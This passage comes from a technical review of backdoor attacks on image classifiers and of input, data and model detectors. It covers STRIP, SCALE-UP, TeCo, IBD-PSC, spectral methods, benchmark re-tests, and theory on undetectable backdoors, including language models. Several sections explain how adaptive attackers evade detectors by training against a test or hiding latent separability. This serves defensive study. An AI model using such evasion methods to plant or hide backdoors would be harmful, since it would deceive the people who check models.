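If the network has no backdoor, every flag is a false alarm. Hou and colleagues ran IBD-PSC on clean networks and found that it flagged less than 0.4% of pictures from the ImageNet subset, 2% to 3% from CIFAR-10, and 6% to 7% of traffic signs. IBD-PSC cannot recover the true class of a flagged picture, so the user can only refuse to classify it. A system reading traffic signs would therefore leave about one sign in sixteen unclassified, even if its network had no backdoor.

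### Triggers that do not survive the disturbance

STRIP's test can destroy delicate triggers. WaNet, for example, slightly warps the whole picture, and blending in another picture probably hides the warping. In three studies on CIFAR-10, STRIP's AUROC against WaNet was 0.475 (Guo and colleagues), 0.395 (Liu and colleagues) and 0.469 (Hou and colleagues), all worse than guessing. Results for input-aware triggers conflict. On the same dataset, Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.283 and Hou and colleagues report 0.962.

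A trigger may survive one disturbance but not another. SCALE-UP had an AUROC of 0.918 against WaNet, but this fell to 0.497 when Guo and colleagues replaced the brightening with random noise. TeCo uses such differences, and its AUROC against WaNet on CIFAR-10 was above 0.91 with both networks that Liu and colleagues tested.

Brightening can also erase a trigger. If the trigger is a white square, multiplying the pixel values can turn the area around it white too, so the square disappears. SCALE-UP also did poorly against the Blend attack in Hou and colleagues' tests, with an AUROC of 0.644 on CIFAR-10 and 0.531 on the ImageNet subset. IBD-PSC, which doesn't alter the image, scored 0.998 and 0.989.

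### Source-specific triggers

A source-specific backdoor needs both the trigger and the features of its source class. If blending in other pictures hides the stop sign, the sticker may no longer work, leaving the network's predictions as uncertain as they would be for a blended clean picture.

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on a CIFAR-10 backdoor with seven source classes. Clean and triggered pictures had different entropy distributions, but a defender would need examples of triggered pictures to use the difference. Gao and colleagues conclude that STRIP is not effective against such triggers. STRIP had an AUROC of 0.431 in Hou and colleagues' test with TaCT, the attack that uses cover images.

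The other tests may not fail in the same way. Against TaCT, TeCo scored 1.000 and IBD-PSC 0.986. SCALE-UP scored only 0.614, although Guo and colleagues had reported 0.971 for a source-specific attack on the same dataset. The two studies used different networks and may have built their backdoors differently. Later re-tests of SCALE-UP also gave mixed results.

### Clean pictures that are unusually stable

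Some clean pictures keep their predicted labels when disturbed. Multiplying the pixel values of a black-and-white picture changes nothing, because black stays at zero and white is already at the maximum. Guo and colleagues warn that SCALE-UP may fail on simple datasets such as MNIST and German traffic signs, possibly because the network has learned the clean pictures so thoroughly that scaling doesn't change their labels either.

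Clean pictures from the target class are especially hard to tell from triggered ones. If a disturbance pushes the network towards "speed limit", an ordinary speed-limit sign keeps its label just as a triggered stop sign does. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues found that SCALE-UP wrongly flagged 54% to 94% of clean pictures from the target class and 19% to 29% of those from other classes. The overall score can still be good, because only a tenth of the clean pictures belong to the target class. Against one attack with invisible triggers, SCALE-UP had an AUROC of 0.942 even though it flagged 94% of the target class's clean pictures.

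IBD-PSC usually avoided flagging clean pictures from the target class. The altered networks tended to move these pictures towards a class that is hard to recognise, such as cats, so confidence in the original label fell. But under the WaNet attack, IBD-PSC flagged 69% of these pictures. At that rate, the defender of a traffic-sign network would lose most of the genuine speed-limit signs along with the fake ones.

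### Attackers who train against the test

An attacker who knows about STRIP can blend triggered pictures with others, give the results random labels and add them to the training data. Gao and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. The backdoor still worked on 99.95% of triggered pictures, and clean and triggered pictures had similar entropies. But the clean pictures' entropies were all above 3.0, close to the maximum, so a defender who checked them before using the network would see that something was wrong.

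A similar attack on SCALE-UP trains the network to classify brightened triggered pictures correctly. It reduced SCALE-UP's AUROC to 0.467, but a little random noise could then disable the trigger.

Liu and colleagues' attack on TeCo requires control of the training. It adds a penalty that makes the model respond similarly to corruption in clean and triggered pictures. The penalty badly weakened a backdoor that used a simple patch. For an attack with a different invisible trigger in each picture, however, TeCo's AUROC fell from 0.868 to 0.591 on CIFAR-10, while attack success stayed at 91.7% and clean accuracy dropped by about three points. The same attack was much easier to detect on two other datasets, where TeCo's AUROC remained at about 0.91.

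Hou and colleagues tried to evade IBD-PSC by training the network to classify clean pictures correctly even when its parameters were enlarged. The lowest AUROC in these tests was 0.819, for WaNet. IBD-PSC selects which layers to alter after it receives the network. In one case, this training led it to start with 15 altered layers instead of 10, including earlier layers that the attacker had not prepared for enlargement.

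## How well do these detectors hold up outside their own papers?

A detector's developers usually choose the datasets, attacks and settings for its first test. Abad and colleagues reviewed these choices in 183 defence papers, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blend, both from 2017. About 58% of the papers covered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the backdoor around it. Only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

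### The same defences on harder data

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, testing 15 defences against five attacks on four kinds of network. They used MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, which has as many small photographs as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-100 with each defence, averaged over attacks and networks. NAD fine-tunes a trained network to remove its backdoor, PDB has the defender plant a protective backdoor, and MetaSift searches the training set for images that are probably clean.

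| Defence | Attack success, 0.5% poison | 1% | 5% | 20% | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% | 47–58% |
| SCALE-UP | 48.6% | 62.4% | 78.0% | 84.3% | 56–63% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% | 62–65% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 61–65% |
| MetaSift | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 9–13% |

Without a defence, the attacks succeeded about 74% of the time on average, and clean accuracy was about 75%. With spectral signatures, attack success averaged 70% over the four poisoning rates, so filtering the data helped very little. Attack success was lower at the 0.5% poisoning rate, probably as much because the attacks were weaker as because the filtering was better.

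But the test was also harsher than it looks, because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. If an attacker relabels images from other classes and sends them all to one target, the formula given earlier for the poisoned share of a class gives 33% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 50% at 1%, 83% at 5% and 95% at 20%. Spectral signatures relies on most of each class being clean, so it was unlikely to work at the two higher rates. A defender would hardly need it at those rates anyway, because the class sizes would reveal the attack. At 20%, the target class would have more than 10,000 images and every other class about 400.

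Abad and colleagues also used the default settings from each defence's published code. They consider this the only fair and realistic choice, but acknowledge that it probably made several defences look worse than they are. For example, spectral signatures needs an estimate of how many images are poisoned, and a default that is too low leaves some poisoned images in the training set.

On ImageNet-1K, only MetaSift worked. It kept attack success at or below 1.4% on average, with clean accuracy of about 71%. With spectral signatures, attack success was at least 83.5% and clean accuracy at most 16%, while NAD reduced clean accuracy to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. On CIFAR-100, however, MetaSift left a network too inaccurate to use. The ImageNet-1K test also included only three working attacks, because the other two, including Narcissus, succeeded less than 2% of the time even without a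 defence.

Abad and colleagues separately tested model detection with Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN, which looks for backdoors by disturbing a network's neurons. All three detected successful BadNets backdoors but missed successful Narcissus ones. This is probably because the Narcissus trigger covers the whole picture and resembles the target class, so searching for an unusually small change doesn't reveal it.

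Independent tests can also contradict each other. In *TROJANZOO*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a common platform for comparing 12 attacks and 15 defences. They set STRIP to flag 5% of clean pictures, and it caught only 7% of pictures with a BadNets trigger. When Qi and colleagues tested STRIP on CIFAR-10 for their paper on confusion training, it caught every BadNets picture but also flagged 10% of clean ones. Trigger strength may explain much of the difference. In *TROJANZOO*, STRIP caught 91% and 99% of the pictures from two other attacks, whose triggers dominated the blended copies.

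### Backdoors that do not form a cluster

Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SCAn and SPECTRE all rely on latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean images form separate groups in the model's latent space. Qi and colleagues tested whether a backdoor can work without this separation. They designed two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, to avoid it by poisoning the training data alone. The table shows the share of 150 poisoned CIFAR-10 images that each detector removed, compared with its average for six existing attacks.

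| Method | Six existing attacks | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 32.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spectral signatures | 76.7% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| SCAn | 70.1% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 99.4% | 6.9% | 0% |

After filtering and retraining, Adap-Patch still worked on at least 93.1% of triggered images and Adap-Blend on at least 62.0%. The result for activation clustering is weak evidence, because that method already missed all the poison from the ordinary Blend attack. The result for SPECTRE is much stronger evidence, because SPECTRE had removed nearly all the poison from every existing attack.

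In an ordinary attack, the network learns that the trigger determines the class, regardless of the rest of the image. It may learn this as a very strong signal or as a shortcut unrelated to its normal task, and either would set the poisoned images apart. The two adaptive attacks make the network less likely to rely on the trigger alone. Its activations for poisoned images then reflect the images' ordinary content as well as the trigger, so they mix with the activations for clean images.

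When Qi and colleagues strengthened this disguise in Adap-Blend, attack success fell from 89.0% to 56.5%. The disguise was also much less effective with 1,000 poisoned images, because a trigger that common produces a strong signal anyway. When Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to find the best line between poisoned and clean images, they still saw a small difference that the detectors had missed.

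### How defenders have responded

The results depended heavily on the choice of network. The experiments in the table used a small network with 270,000 parameters. Qi and colleagues used one with 11.2 million for their confusion-training paper, and the Adap-Blend poison separated much more clearly. With the larger network, SPECTRE found most of the poison from both attacks on CIFAR-10, but it also flagged 2.0% of clean images instead of 0.5%, which may account for part of the improvement. It still found none of the poison on traffic signs.

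Qi and colleagues argue that defenders should make more use of their "home field" advantage, the freedom to choose a network and a training method that expose poisoned samples. Their example, confusion training, worked against both adaptive attacks on both datasets.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) gives some further support for this argument. Its simulated attacker tries to make a network's features for poisoned images resemble those for clean ones. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 80.84% of the time on CIFAR-10, though a clean accuracy of 75.58% might have made the owner suspicious. The paper's defence, which trains separate branches of the network on poisoned and clean features, cut attack success to 1.90% and raised clean accuracy to 90.03%. According to the paper, the resemblance depended on a special training objective and did not carry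 over when the defender trained without it.

Other researchers still look for poison in the activations. *TED-LaST* (2025) presents a detector for attacks that make poisoned and clean inputs harder to separate in latent space. The detector uses the labels and gives some layers more weight than others.

SentiNet examines the image itself, searching for small regions that determine the prediction. In Qi and colleagues' tests, it caught 94.4% of the Adap-Patch poison on CIFAR-10 and all of it on traffic signs. It caught less than 2% of the Adap-Blend poison on either dataset, because the Adap-Blend trigger is a faint image spread over the whole picture, not a small region.

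### Where each attack leaves traces

In October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues measured the traces that ten attacks leave in three spaces. In input space, they measured how much the trigger changes the picture. In feature space, they measured how well the activations of triggered pictures separate from those of clean ones. In parameter space, they looked for parts of the network that are unusually sensitive to the trigger or unusually influential on the output.

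The table gives each attack's average percentile among the backdoored networks for the same dataset. A low number means a small trace.

| Attack | Trigger | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 37 | 70 | 69 |
| Blend | Blended image | 62 | 59 | 45 |
| WaNet | Warping | 31 | 56 | 69 |
| BppAttack | Coarser colours | 15 | 67 | 70 |
| Adap-Patch | Patches | 57 | 23 | 52 |
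| Adap-Blend | Blended image | 69 | 34 | 40 |
| Narcissus | Optimised pattern | 89 | 37 | 38 |
| Grond | Optimised pattern | 42 | 33 | 19 |
| DFST | Style filter | 86 | 87 | 52 |
| DFBA | Patch, with edited weights | 27 | 100 | 91 |

No attack was the stealthiest in all three spaces. BppAttack changes the picture least but leaves large traces inside the network. Adap-Patch is the stealthiest in feature space and about average in the other two. Grond, which Abad and colleagues had cited as stealthy in all three, comes closest to that in these measurements, but BadNets, WaNet, BppAttack and DFBA all change the picture less.

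Measurements within the same space tended to agree, with average rank correlations of 0.66 for input, 0.57 for feature and 0.27 for parameter space. (A correlation of 1 means the same ranking, and 0 means no relation.) Between spaces, the average was $-0.11$ for input and feature, $-0.24$ for input and parameter, and 0.35 for feature and parameter. With only ten attacks, the negative figures are uncertain, and both confidence intervals include zero. The data show that a small trace in the picture is a poor guide to the traces elsewhere, but they don't establish that hiding a trigger in the picture makes the backdoor more visible inside the network.

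A small trace can also mean that the backdoor hardly works. Tajalli and colleagues tried Adap-Patch on four datasets at two poisoning rates. It reached 80% attack success in only one of the eight cases, CIFAR-10 with 0.3% poison. At 5% poison, its success ranged from 20.2% to 66.7%. They trained the successful case 14 more times, and 13 of the 15 runs reached 80%. In every run, the poisoned images formed a less distinct cluster than in any of 28 networks with other backdoors. Adap-Patch therefore repeatedly challenges latent separability on CIFAR-10, but the attack is far less dependable elsewhere.

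The type of network matters too. Tajalli and colleagues ranked eight attacks by their traces in feature space on three networks. The rankings for two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, agreed on roughly 24 of the 28 pairs of attacks. The rankings for ResNet18 and a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, agreed on only about 19 pairs, when 14 would be expected by chance. This is partly because some attacks failed on the transformer. WaNet's success rate fell from 98.5% on ResNet18 to 22.1% on the transformer, and BppAttack's fell from 99.8% to 3.5%.

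Tajalli and colleagues also ran ten defences, including Neural Cleanse, SPECTRE, spectral signatures and STRIP. After they adjusted for the dataset and the strength of each attack, a small trace in one space was most closely associated with evading defences that operate in that space. No measurement predicted evasion of all ten, and a large trace doesn't guarantee that a detector will find the backdoor. Most of the measurements require the trigger or a list of the poisoned images, which a real defender doesn't have.

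### Would several detectors together do better?

Abbasi and colleagues recommend combining data filtering, robust training and model inspection. The measurements above suggest combining detectors that work in different spaces, because adding more detectors that use the same activations may help very little. Removing every image flagged by any of the four methods in Qi and colleagues' first table would have caught at most 20.2% of the Adap-Blend poison and 10.0% of the Adap-Patch poison. Tamang's fusion of spectral signatures and activation clustering could have the same weakness, since both methods depend on the poison standing out in activation space.

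Qi and colleagues' later results allow a similar calculation for SentiNet and SPECTRE, which use different signals. On CIFAR-10, removing every image that either detector flagged would catch at least 94.4% of the Adap-Patch poison and 90.2% of the Adap-Blend poison, and would lose at most 7% of the clean images. Removing only the images that both flagged would lose fewer clean images but catch at most 1.4% of the Adap-Blend poison. On traffic signs, removing every image that either flagged would catch only 1.7% of the Adap-Blend poison, because SPECTRE found none of it.

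Pang and colleagues found a similar pattern for Neural Cleanse and STRIP. Neural Cleanse gave the target class an anomaly index above 2 for six of eight attacks. It missed IMC, which optimises the trigger and the network together, and an attack that adds an extra module to the network. STRIP caught 99% of the IMC pictures but only 10% of those from the other attack, though a user who checked the architecture might notice the extra module.

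Pang and colleagues also tested a combination of two detectors, STRIP and ABS, against an attacker who had adapted only to STRIP. They modified IMC to evade STRIP, and with a trigger of six by six pixels, the share of triggered pictures that STRIP caught fell by more than 85 percentage points. They then ran ABS, which looks for neurons that push the output strongly towards one class, on a network with a backdoor adapted to STRIP. ABS detected the backdoor and found small working triggers for all ten classes. Their explanation is that evading STRIP required training the network to ignore faint versions of the trigger, which made the backdoor easier for ABS to find.

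This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers one attack and one pair of detectors, and the attacker had prepared only for STRIP. When Pang and colleagues adapted IMC to ABS, ABS also became less effective. An attacker who prepared for both detectors at once might evade both, though the two goals could conflict.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* combines evidence from the suspect network and CLIP, so an attacker may have to evade both models. In one test, the attacker poisoned 5% of the data and varied the trigger's strength from image to image. The method missed many images with a faint trigger but caught most of those with a strong one.

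A second detector is also useful for checking a repair. Pang and colleagues retrained a backdoored network to ignore the trigger that Neural Cleanse had reconstructed, and Neural Cleanse then found no backdoor. But ABS found a small trigger for each of the ten classes, and these triggers each worked about 94% of the time. Before the repair, only one class had a small trigger that worked.

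## Is backdoor detection possible in principle?

Each detector relies on an assumption about the trigger, the data or the attacker, and attackers have evaded many detectors by violating those assumptions. Theorists have asked whether a better detector could always catch such attacks. The answer depends on what the defender can see, how much computation they can use and what the attacker controls.

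### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Their attacker trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. Let $h$ be a classifier from honest training and $\tilde h$ one from the attacker. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $A$, the difference

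$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big|$$

is negligible. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

In the black-box version of the result, where the defender can only query the classifier, an attacker can backdoor any classifier undetectably if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. This holds even if the defender can read the weights, so trigger inversion would fail. However, a defender who reads the weights might notice that the attacker has added something, because this version is not designed to hide the addition.

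In the white-box version, the defender sees the architecture, the weights and the training data, and still can't tell the two classifiers apart. But the proof covers far fewer networks. The main case is a network with one hidden layer, trained with a method called random Fourier features:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

Training adjusts only the output weights $w_i$, while the random numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ stay fixed. The attacker can run the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, an assumption that also underlies encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for one-hidden-layer networks with random ReLU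 features, assuming that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in noisy data. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE could detect these backdoors only by solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

These results don't show that an ordinary poisoned network is undetectable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proof assumes a single-layer network whose weights, unlike a pretrained network's, come from a known random distribution. The attacker also has to control the training, or at least its random numbers, whereas many attackers can only contribute data. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their sense, because spectral methods already detect some of it.

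According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a 2024 construction extends the result to a wider class of networks, including language models, but relies on a cryptographic tool that is far too slow for practical use. The same paper presents backdoors in deep networks that no test can detect, however much computation it uses. Such results may be difficult to put into practice. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) reports that parts of the 2022 construction are harder to implement than the theory suggests.

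### What an attacker can hide through labels alone

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who work only through the labels of poisoned examples. The paper proves a limit on their ability to install a trigger-recognition rule that the defender can't work out.

Suppose the attacker labels a set $S$ of $m$ examples according to the rule, and a network trained on them responds to the right inputs. Let $B$ be 1 if the backdoor takes effect on an input and 0 otherwise. Then

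$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S),\, x)$$

is itself a learned copy of the rule. A defender who has $m$ labelled examples can run the same training and obtain an equally accurate copy. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models. With a simple secret rule, attack success and the defender's reconstruction improved together, and with a cryptographically hard rule both stayed at chance.

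The defender's examples must include triggered inputs, which defenders usually lack. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs or edit the weights. It concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not deciding whether a network has a backdoor.

### Why no detector works against every attack

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) puts no limit on the defender's computation. In its version of model detection, a coin flip determines whether the training set is clean or poisoned. Clean examples come from a distribution $P_0$. In a poisoned set, each example comes from the attacker's distribution $P_b$ with probability $\gamma$ and from $P_0$ otherwise. The detector has to guess the result of the coin flip, and random guessing gives an error rate of $\alpha = 1/2$.

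A real defender would have the trained network and perhaps some clean examples. Pichler and colleagues gave the detector much more: the whole training set and exact knowledge of $P_0$. They also assumed that poisoned examples are very different from clean ones. The total variation distance between $P_0$ and $P_b$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example, had to be at least $1-\beta$. Even so, a detector that keeps its error at or below $\alpha$ for every such pair of distributions needs a training set of at least about

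$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal X|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

examples, where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of possible examples. (This is a simplified form of their bound for large $|\mathcal X|$.) With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the minimum is $10^{942}$ images for MNIST and $10^{3697}$ for CIFAR-10. If the number of possible examples is infinite, no detector can guarantee better results than guessing.

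The square root comes from the same reasoning as the birthday problem. Suppose clean examples are equally likely to be any of the $|\mathcal X|$ possibilities, and the attacker draws only from a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of them. Any single poisoned example then looks just like a clean one. The detector can begin to tell poisoned data from clean data only when examples start to repeat, which takes roughly $\sqrt{|\mathcal X|}$ draws.

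The count $|\mathcal X|$ includes every possible grid of pixels, and nearly all of those look like noise. Real photographs are much more regular, but the theorem requires a detector to work even if the clean data look like noise. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can succeed in particular cases. Their result is about universal detectors, which assume nothing about the attacker.

For example, a detector might project labelled points onto a fixed direction and check whether the results have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the direction can reverse labels and move points without changing that distribution. When about half of 150 points were poisoned, the test gave a p-value of 0.24, which is too high to flag the data as unusual.

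Universal detection is possible if there are few enough possible examples. Pichler and colleagues proved that some detector achieves an error rate of $\alpha$ whenever

$$N > \frac{|\mathcal X|^2}{2\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal X|}{\alpha}$$

With 10% poison and the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as before, this guarantee requires about 26,500 training examples if there are ten possible distinct examples, and about 3.8 million if there are a hundred. It might be useful for a small table of categorical data, but not for images.

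### When a trigger is just another feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a related argument in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to classify other things as cats when they had a hat. But each poisoned picture was fairly plausible and had the right label, so it isn't obvious why a detector should flag it. Sometimes the attacker doesn't even need to poison the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 networks.

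Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. Existing defences make such assumptions, often without stating them. Some assume that poisoned and clean examples are separable in the network's latent space, some that triggers are small, and some that poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean ones. A clean-label attack can violate the last assumption.

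They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a given feature, let $g(k)$ be the network's average performance on examples that have it, when exactly $k$ other examples with the feature are in the training set. The strength of the feature is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

or the improvement from adding one more such example. A successful backdoor must be strong for some $k$, because the network ignores the trigger when there is no poison and responds to it when all the poison is present. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger.

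To estimate strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 set and measured how each training image affected the output on every other training image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another's labels, and usually removed the 10% of images that appeared most often in such groups. In one test, with wrong labels on 1.5% of the images, the undefended network correctly classified 19.9% of triggered test images. Retraining without the removed images raised this to 85.1%, compared with 31.0% for spectral signatures and 19.7% for activation clustering. The method reached at least 83% in all eight tests. An older method, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better in six tests but worse in the other two, which used simple clean-label attacks.

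The assumption failed in one of the tests with 5% poison. A random half of the training set contained so much poison that one more poisoned image made almost no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues checked their strength estimates against the known poison and found an AUROC of only 0.61. The AUROC rose to 0.99 when they trained on random 30% subsets instead, but a defender would not know in advance which size to use. The method could also cause false alarms, because the strongest feature in a clean dataset is a natural one.

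### Triggers in clean networks

Patterns found by optimisation, as well as natural features, can act as triggers in a clean network. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes an optimised patch that made a clean ImageNet network assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. Reese and colleagues sometimes call such natural trojans "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies that someone planted them deliberately.

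The TrojAI evaluators looked for natural trojans by checking which clean networks the teams' detectors misjudged. In nine of twelve rounds, which included text as well as images, at least half of the teams misjudged the same 4% to 14% of clean networks. In the other three rounds, at least half misjudged only one or two of the same networks. The misjudged networks had often received stronger adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist altered inputs, and in some rounds many of them came from the same dataset. But the detectors had no trouble with other networks that had the same settings. The shared mistakes might come from natural trojans or from a weakness common to the detectors.

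The evaluators then tested the last image-classification round directly. They optimised patches of different sizes and positions to make clean and backdoored networks misclassify traffic signs. Large patches often worked on both kinds of network, probably because the network treated the patch as the main sign. Patches covering 5% to 15% of the sign most closely matched the planted triggers. In backdoored networks, some of these patches were copies of the planted trigger. None of the others worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked nearly every time.

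Reese and colleagues conclude that natural trojans did not seem to distort the programme's scores. They left for future work whether networks with more natural trojans cause more false alarms. Their result also depends on the TrojAI networks having some protection against adversarial examples, and on the patches having to resemble the programme's own triggers. Without those conditions, a clean network can look very much like a backdoored one, as shown by the patch that worked on 93.82% of ImageNet pictures.

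The evaluators also proposed a score for natural trojans that doesn't involve patches. It measures how much the error rate changes when one property of a picture changes but its true class stays the same. They tried it on a network that sorts satellite pictures by type of facility. For military facilities, the error rate in pictures taken between 8 and 9 a.m. differed from the rate at other times by 14.3 standard errors. They found this window by searching many for the largest difference, which exaggerates the score, though probably not enough to explain a gap that large.

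Natural trojans make "backdoor" harder to define. If the word means any small pattern that reliably changes a network's output, some clean networks have backdoors, and a detector that flags them is correct. If it means only a pattern that an attacker planted, whether a network has a backdoor depends on its history, which may not be possible to infer from its behaviour. A company deciding whether to use a traffic-sign network may want to know about both kinds, but a company deciding whether to accuse its supplier of sabotage needs to know whether the pattern was planted.

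### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study input detection as a game between an attacker and a defender, using functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal D$ and an original function $f$ from a known class $\mathcal F$.
2. A random draw from $\mathcal D$ determines the trigger $x^*$.
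3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender sees the whole function, including its code or weights. The main restriction on the attacker is that the trigger $x^*$ is random and comes after the choice of $f$. Without this restriction, the defender could do no better than guessing. For example, suppose the attacker could choose both functions after seeing $x^*$, and each function answers 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could make $f$ answer 1 on $x^*$ and $f^*$ answer 1 on some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that answers 1 on one random input, together with an unrelated random input. The restriction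 favours the defender, because a real attacker can choose the trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign.

If computation is unlimited, the result depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

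where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Detection is reliable only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. The more flexible the class, the fewer inputs the backdoor may affect.

The defender wins by learning a replacement for the suspect function from its outputs. The defender collects outputs on random inputs, uses them to predict the output on the input in question, and compares the prediction with the actual output. Each sample must be small enough that it probably contains no altered inputs. Because some samples may still contain them, the defender repeats the process and takes a majority vote. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the defender can use samples of 200,000 inputs, each with at most a 20% chance of including an altered one. With enough votes, the defender provably wins at least 98.5% of the time. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, the samples would have to shrink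 to about 2,000 inputs, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

This strategy can take exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples, the defender can use it to win efficiently. Christiano and colleagues also proved that the class of all polynomial-size circuits has no efficient defence, assuming one-way functions and a way of scrambling programs called indistinguishability obfuscation. Large neural networks can represent such circuits, so under these assumptions no efficient detector can win against every large network, even with a random trigger. However, ordinary training may never produce the scrambled networks used in the proof.

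Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a defender can detect the trigger by counting the tests. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and the backdoor changes at most one input in $10^{12}$. If $f$ and $f^*$ reach their answers on $x^*$ after $a$ and $b$ tests, they disagree on at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of inputs, so $a+b$ must be at least 40, and at least one of the trees must apply 20 or more tests. The original tree applies that many on fewer than 0.1% of random inputs, because each leaf at that depth receives less than a millionth of them. If the tree applies 20 or more tests, the defender can therefore be fairly confident that the input is a trigger.

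This defence works because the tree's structure makes an unusual exception visible. It is unknown whether a similar shortcut exists for neural networks. Christiano and colleagues leave the question open even for the simpler case of circuits with few layers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to get rid of a backdoor without detecting it. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors describes one such method, which averages a classifier's output over noisy copies of the input. It works if the true answers vary smoothly and the attacker's change to the input is smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare a larger change. Further training isn't a reliable alternative, because the paper also proves that an attacker can convert any network into one that gives the same answers but that gradient descent can't change.

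Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, query the network at random points and use the results to work out the answer for a suspicious input. They avoid querying near the input itself because the attacker may have corrupted every answer there.

Suppose the correct output is a linear function of the input. The defender can estimate its value at $x^*$ from the network's outputs at two random points on a line through $x^*$, without using the network's output at $x^*$ itself. For example, if the network outputs 10 at a distance of 2 from $x^*$ and 13 at a distance of 3 in the same direction, the line gives 4 at $x^*$. The defender chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, is a typical random input, which an accurate network will probably get right. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. The number of queries doesn't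 grow with the number of input variables $n$, whereas learning the function from scratch takes at least on the order of $n$ labelled examples.

However, extending the line magnifies small errors. In the basic version, the network's answers must usually be $20n$ times as accurate as the result the defender wants. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 numbers, that means 61,440 times as accurate. If the noise in the true labels is harmless and the defender has some trusted labelled examples, an improved version reduces the growth in error from order $n$ to order $n^{9/10}$. Ignoring constants, that is from about 3,100 to about 1,400 for the same picture. A third version handles polynomials of degree $k$ but, ignoring constants, magnifies errors by up to about $(nk^2)^k$, which is about 150 million for a quadratic function with 3,072 inputs.

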